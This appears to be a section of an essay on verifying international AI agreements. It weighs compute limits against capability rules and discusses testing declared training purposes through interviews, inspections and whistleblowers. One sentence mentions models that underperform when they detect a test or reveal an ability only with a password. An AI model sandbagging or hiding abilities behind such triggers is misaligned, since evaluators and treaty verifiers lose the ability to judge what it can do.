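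Small runs like the laboratory's pilot matter because developers often look for better algorithms by experimenting on small models. A treaty that permits every pilot also permits research that will make the treaty's compute limit obsolete. Baker and colleagues mention restricting algorithm experiments that use a lot of compute, as a way to gain time that has significant drawbacks. The pilot in the example uses 64 chips for less than a day, so that restriction would not affect it.

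Rules about a model's abilities would be less affected by this kind of progress. Shavit gives the example of a rule that a model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code must not score above a certain level on a chosen test. Such a rule is narrower than a general compute limit and doesn't become outdated merely because training becomes more efficient. But it depends on the test, and some models may perform worse than they can when they detect a test, while others may reveal an ability only in response to a password. The small pilot would pass in any case, since it has no dangerous abilities. Testing a model's abilities also doesn't establish its purpose, since a hospital's security team and a criminal gang would both want a model that scores well at finding software flaws.

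How much these errors matter depends on what a treaty is meant to prevent. If governments fear very large models regardless of who builds them, a compute limit addresses that fear directly and the trainer's purpose is irrelevant. If they fear a particular use, such as cyberattack, any rule about computation can only approximate the goal, and its drafters have to decide how much harmless work to forbid in order to catch more harmful work. A broad ban on "military AI" is probably the hardest case, because so much of the computing behind it is ordinary.

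Designers of verification systems generally don't claim to have made this decision. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* treats replaying declared work exactly and judging whether that work was legal as separate stages. It covers neither stage, and it also leaves open which work the law should allow. Baker and colleagues likewise say that writing good technical rules is an unsolved problem outside their scope. Shavit wanted more research on how to choose limits because, in 2023, nobody could reliably predict a model's capabilities from the scale of its training run.

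### Testing a declaration against human evidence

A transcript can't establish why a run was done, so a verifier who wants to know has to ask people. The transcript makes their answers much easier to test. If a company says only that it does "educational research", almost nothing could disprove the claim. Attaching that description to a particular transcript makes it a claim about one run, on known dates, with known data and settings. A verifier could also require the company to name the team that ordered the run, the intended users and the planned release date. A false declaration may then require some false details, which other people may know are false.

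*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspections of AI developers that combine interviews with audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews. Inspectors who have studied the laboratory's transcripts could question its engineers separately, asking why a tool for school laptops required 30 trial models in five sizes, who wanted the results and which teachers tried the product. These questions should be easy for a team with an honest purpose, but a team with a cover story has to agree on many small details in advance, without knowing which ones the inspectors will raise.

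Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has declared. An employee who doesn't know that the company is breaking a treaty may still notice that a declaration is wrong. For example, an engineer might see the description "teaching tool" and remember that nobody on the project ever mentioned schools. To protect people who report false declarations, the company would regularly send many employees to an office the verifier controls, so that a visit wouldn't single anyone out. Money can also encourage people to report. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money.

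Verifiers can also ask whether a declared purpose makes sense for the organisation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Even if every calculation in the record were correct, the claim would still need explaining.

Because a published hash keeps the transcript fixed, verifiers can still make these comparisons years later. Baker and colleagues suggest storing code and data securely so that verifiers can re-examine them when their methods improve, which might deter violations that take years to complete. Suppose the laboratory's large model comes to light two years after the pilot, with the same unusual data mixture and the same learning-rate schedule. The old transcript would then be evidence that the "teaching tool" had another purpose. The evidence would be weaker if the recipe was common,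 and it would come too late to prevent the large run.

Human evidence is least reliable for small projects. One or two engineers can train a model with a billion weights in an afternoon, and they may sincerely believe it is for schools because their director told them so. Only the director could then reveal the truth. People can also lie in interviews, and no reliable lie detector exists. Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because governments could abuse it. They would also limit interviews to agreed topics to protect trade secrets, which might rule out the most revealing questions.

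An outside assessor who works inside the company may learn more than an occasional inspector. Before a run begins, they might hear why the company wants it, and they could later compare that reason with the declared purpose. But a state with a secret weapons programme would probably not let a rival's assessors into the meetings that mattered.

This kind of evidence will often leave a verifier suspicious but unsure. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses: asking for clarification, investigating a particular point, demanding closer monitoring of some activities, requiring a temporary pause, and imposing partial penalties. The laboratory's 30 trial runs might justify the first two. If its engineers then gave conflicting accounts of who had ordered the runs, the verifier would have grounds to monitor the laboratory's next large run more closely.
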